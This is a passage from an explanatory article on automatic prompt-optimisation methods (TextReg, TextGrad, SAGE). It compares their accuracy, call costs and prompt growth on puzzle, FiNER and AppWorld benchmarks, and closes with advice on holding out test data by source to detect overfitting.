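TextReg did best on all four, beating ordinary TextGrad by 5 to 9 points. On the ordering puzzles, however, TextGrad had made the prompts worse than a fixed request to think step by step, and TextReg beat that fixed prompt by only about two points. TextReg also makes about twice as many model calls as TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad generate several revisions at each step and pick one, which used slightly more calls than TextReg, TextReg's lead shrank to between 0.5 and 5.4 points.

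The lead was also small with a stronger executing model, Qwen2.5-32B, where TextReg's prompts beat TextGrad's by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant rules, although they solved most of these puzzles anyway, which left less room for improvement.

TextReg did better than TextGrad on the harder puzzles but slightly worse on the original kind. On new three-object puzzles, it scored 0.7 points lower for ordering and 3.8 points lower for swaps. A team that expects its future messages to resemble the archive might reasonably prefer TextGrad's more specialised prompt.

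These puzzles have answers that follow from logic, so a narrow rule is nearly always a mistake. In a labelling task, a narrow rule may be what is needed. The rule that companies count as "human beings" in TREC seems to cover a single case, and no general principle would replace it. TextReg's first step might discard such a rule if it came from one error, although the RuleBank would make it more likely to be kept if the same correction recurred. For labelling, counting how many errors support a rule seems safer than rejecting rules because they are specific.

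### Prompt length as a warning sign

Fu and colleagues also tracked prompt length during optimisation. Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while average accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens and accuracy rose to 47.0%. A third method, REVOLVE, had the shortest final prompts, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%, so keeping a prompt short isn't enough if its rules aren't useful.

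The SAGE study includes a more extreme case of growth. In SAGE, several AI agents analyse the current prompt's errors by writing and running code. One agent proposes explanations, others count how many errors each one covers, and others write revised prompts. Zhu and colleagues compared SAGE with two simpler searches that receive only a summary of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for all three methods, and DeepSeek-V3.1 used them.

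In the FiNER test, the model sorts items in financial documents into many similar categories. SAGE kept adding rules to separate one category from another, and its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens, while the prompts from the simpler searches levelled off at about 3,000. SAGE had the highest training accuracy, but on the 441 test items it scored 76.5%, compared with 77.5% for the simplest search and 70.7% for the original prompt.

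Zhu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer to the test set. That slightly overstates the problem, because a one-point difference on 441 items could easily be chance, and the long prompt still did much better than the original. But the extra 9,000 tokens brought no measurable benefit on new items, and at GPT-6 Luna's uncached price they would add $90 to the cost of 100,000 classifications. The FiNER test items come from the same dataset as the training items, so the result shows overfitting to particular examples, not failure on a new kind of document.

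More analysis doesn't always produce longer prompts. On AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by operating everyday apps, SAGE produced the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens. They scored 79.2%, while the best of the simpler searches scored 79.8% with prompts twice as long. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SAGE's analysis found specific causes that took few words to fix. The Prompt-MII instructions got worse with more than 20 examples, although they hardly grew. Length is a reason to check a prompt, but you can't tell from length alone whether the prompt has overfitted.

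For a support team, the best check is to hold out messages by source instead of at random. If an outage in March produced 200 nearly identical complaints, a random split spreads them across the training and test sets, so a rule about that outage will seem to generalise. Holding out the most recent month, or all the messages about one product, avoids this. If the instruction scores 88% on random held-out messages but 75% on the latest month, the team should read the new errors before asking a model to revise anything, because the instruction may be too narrow or the labellers may have changed their policy.
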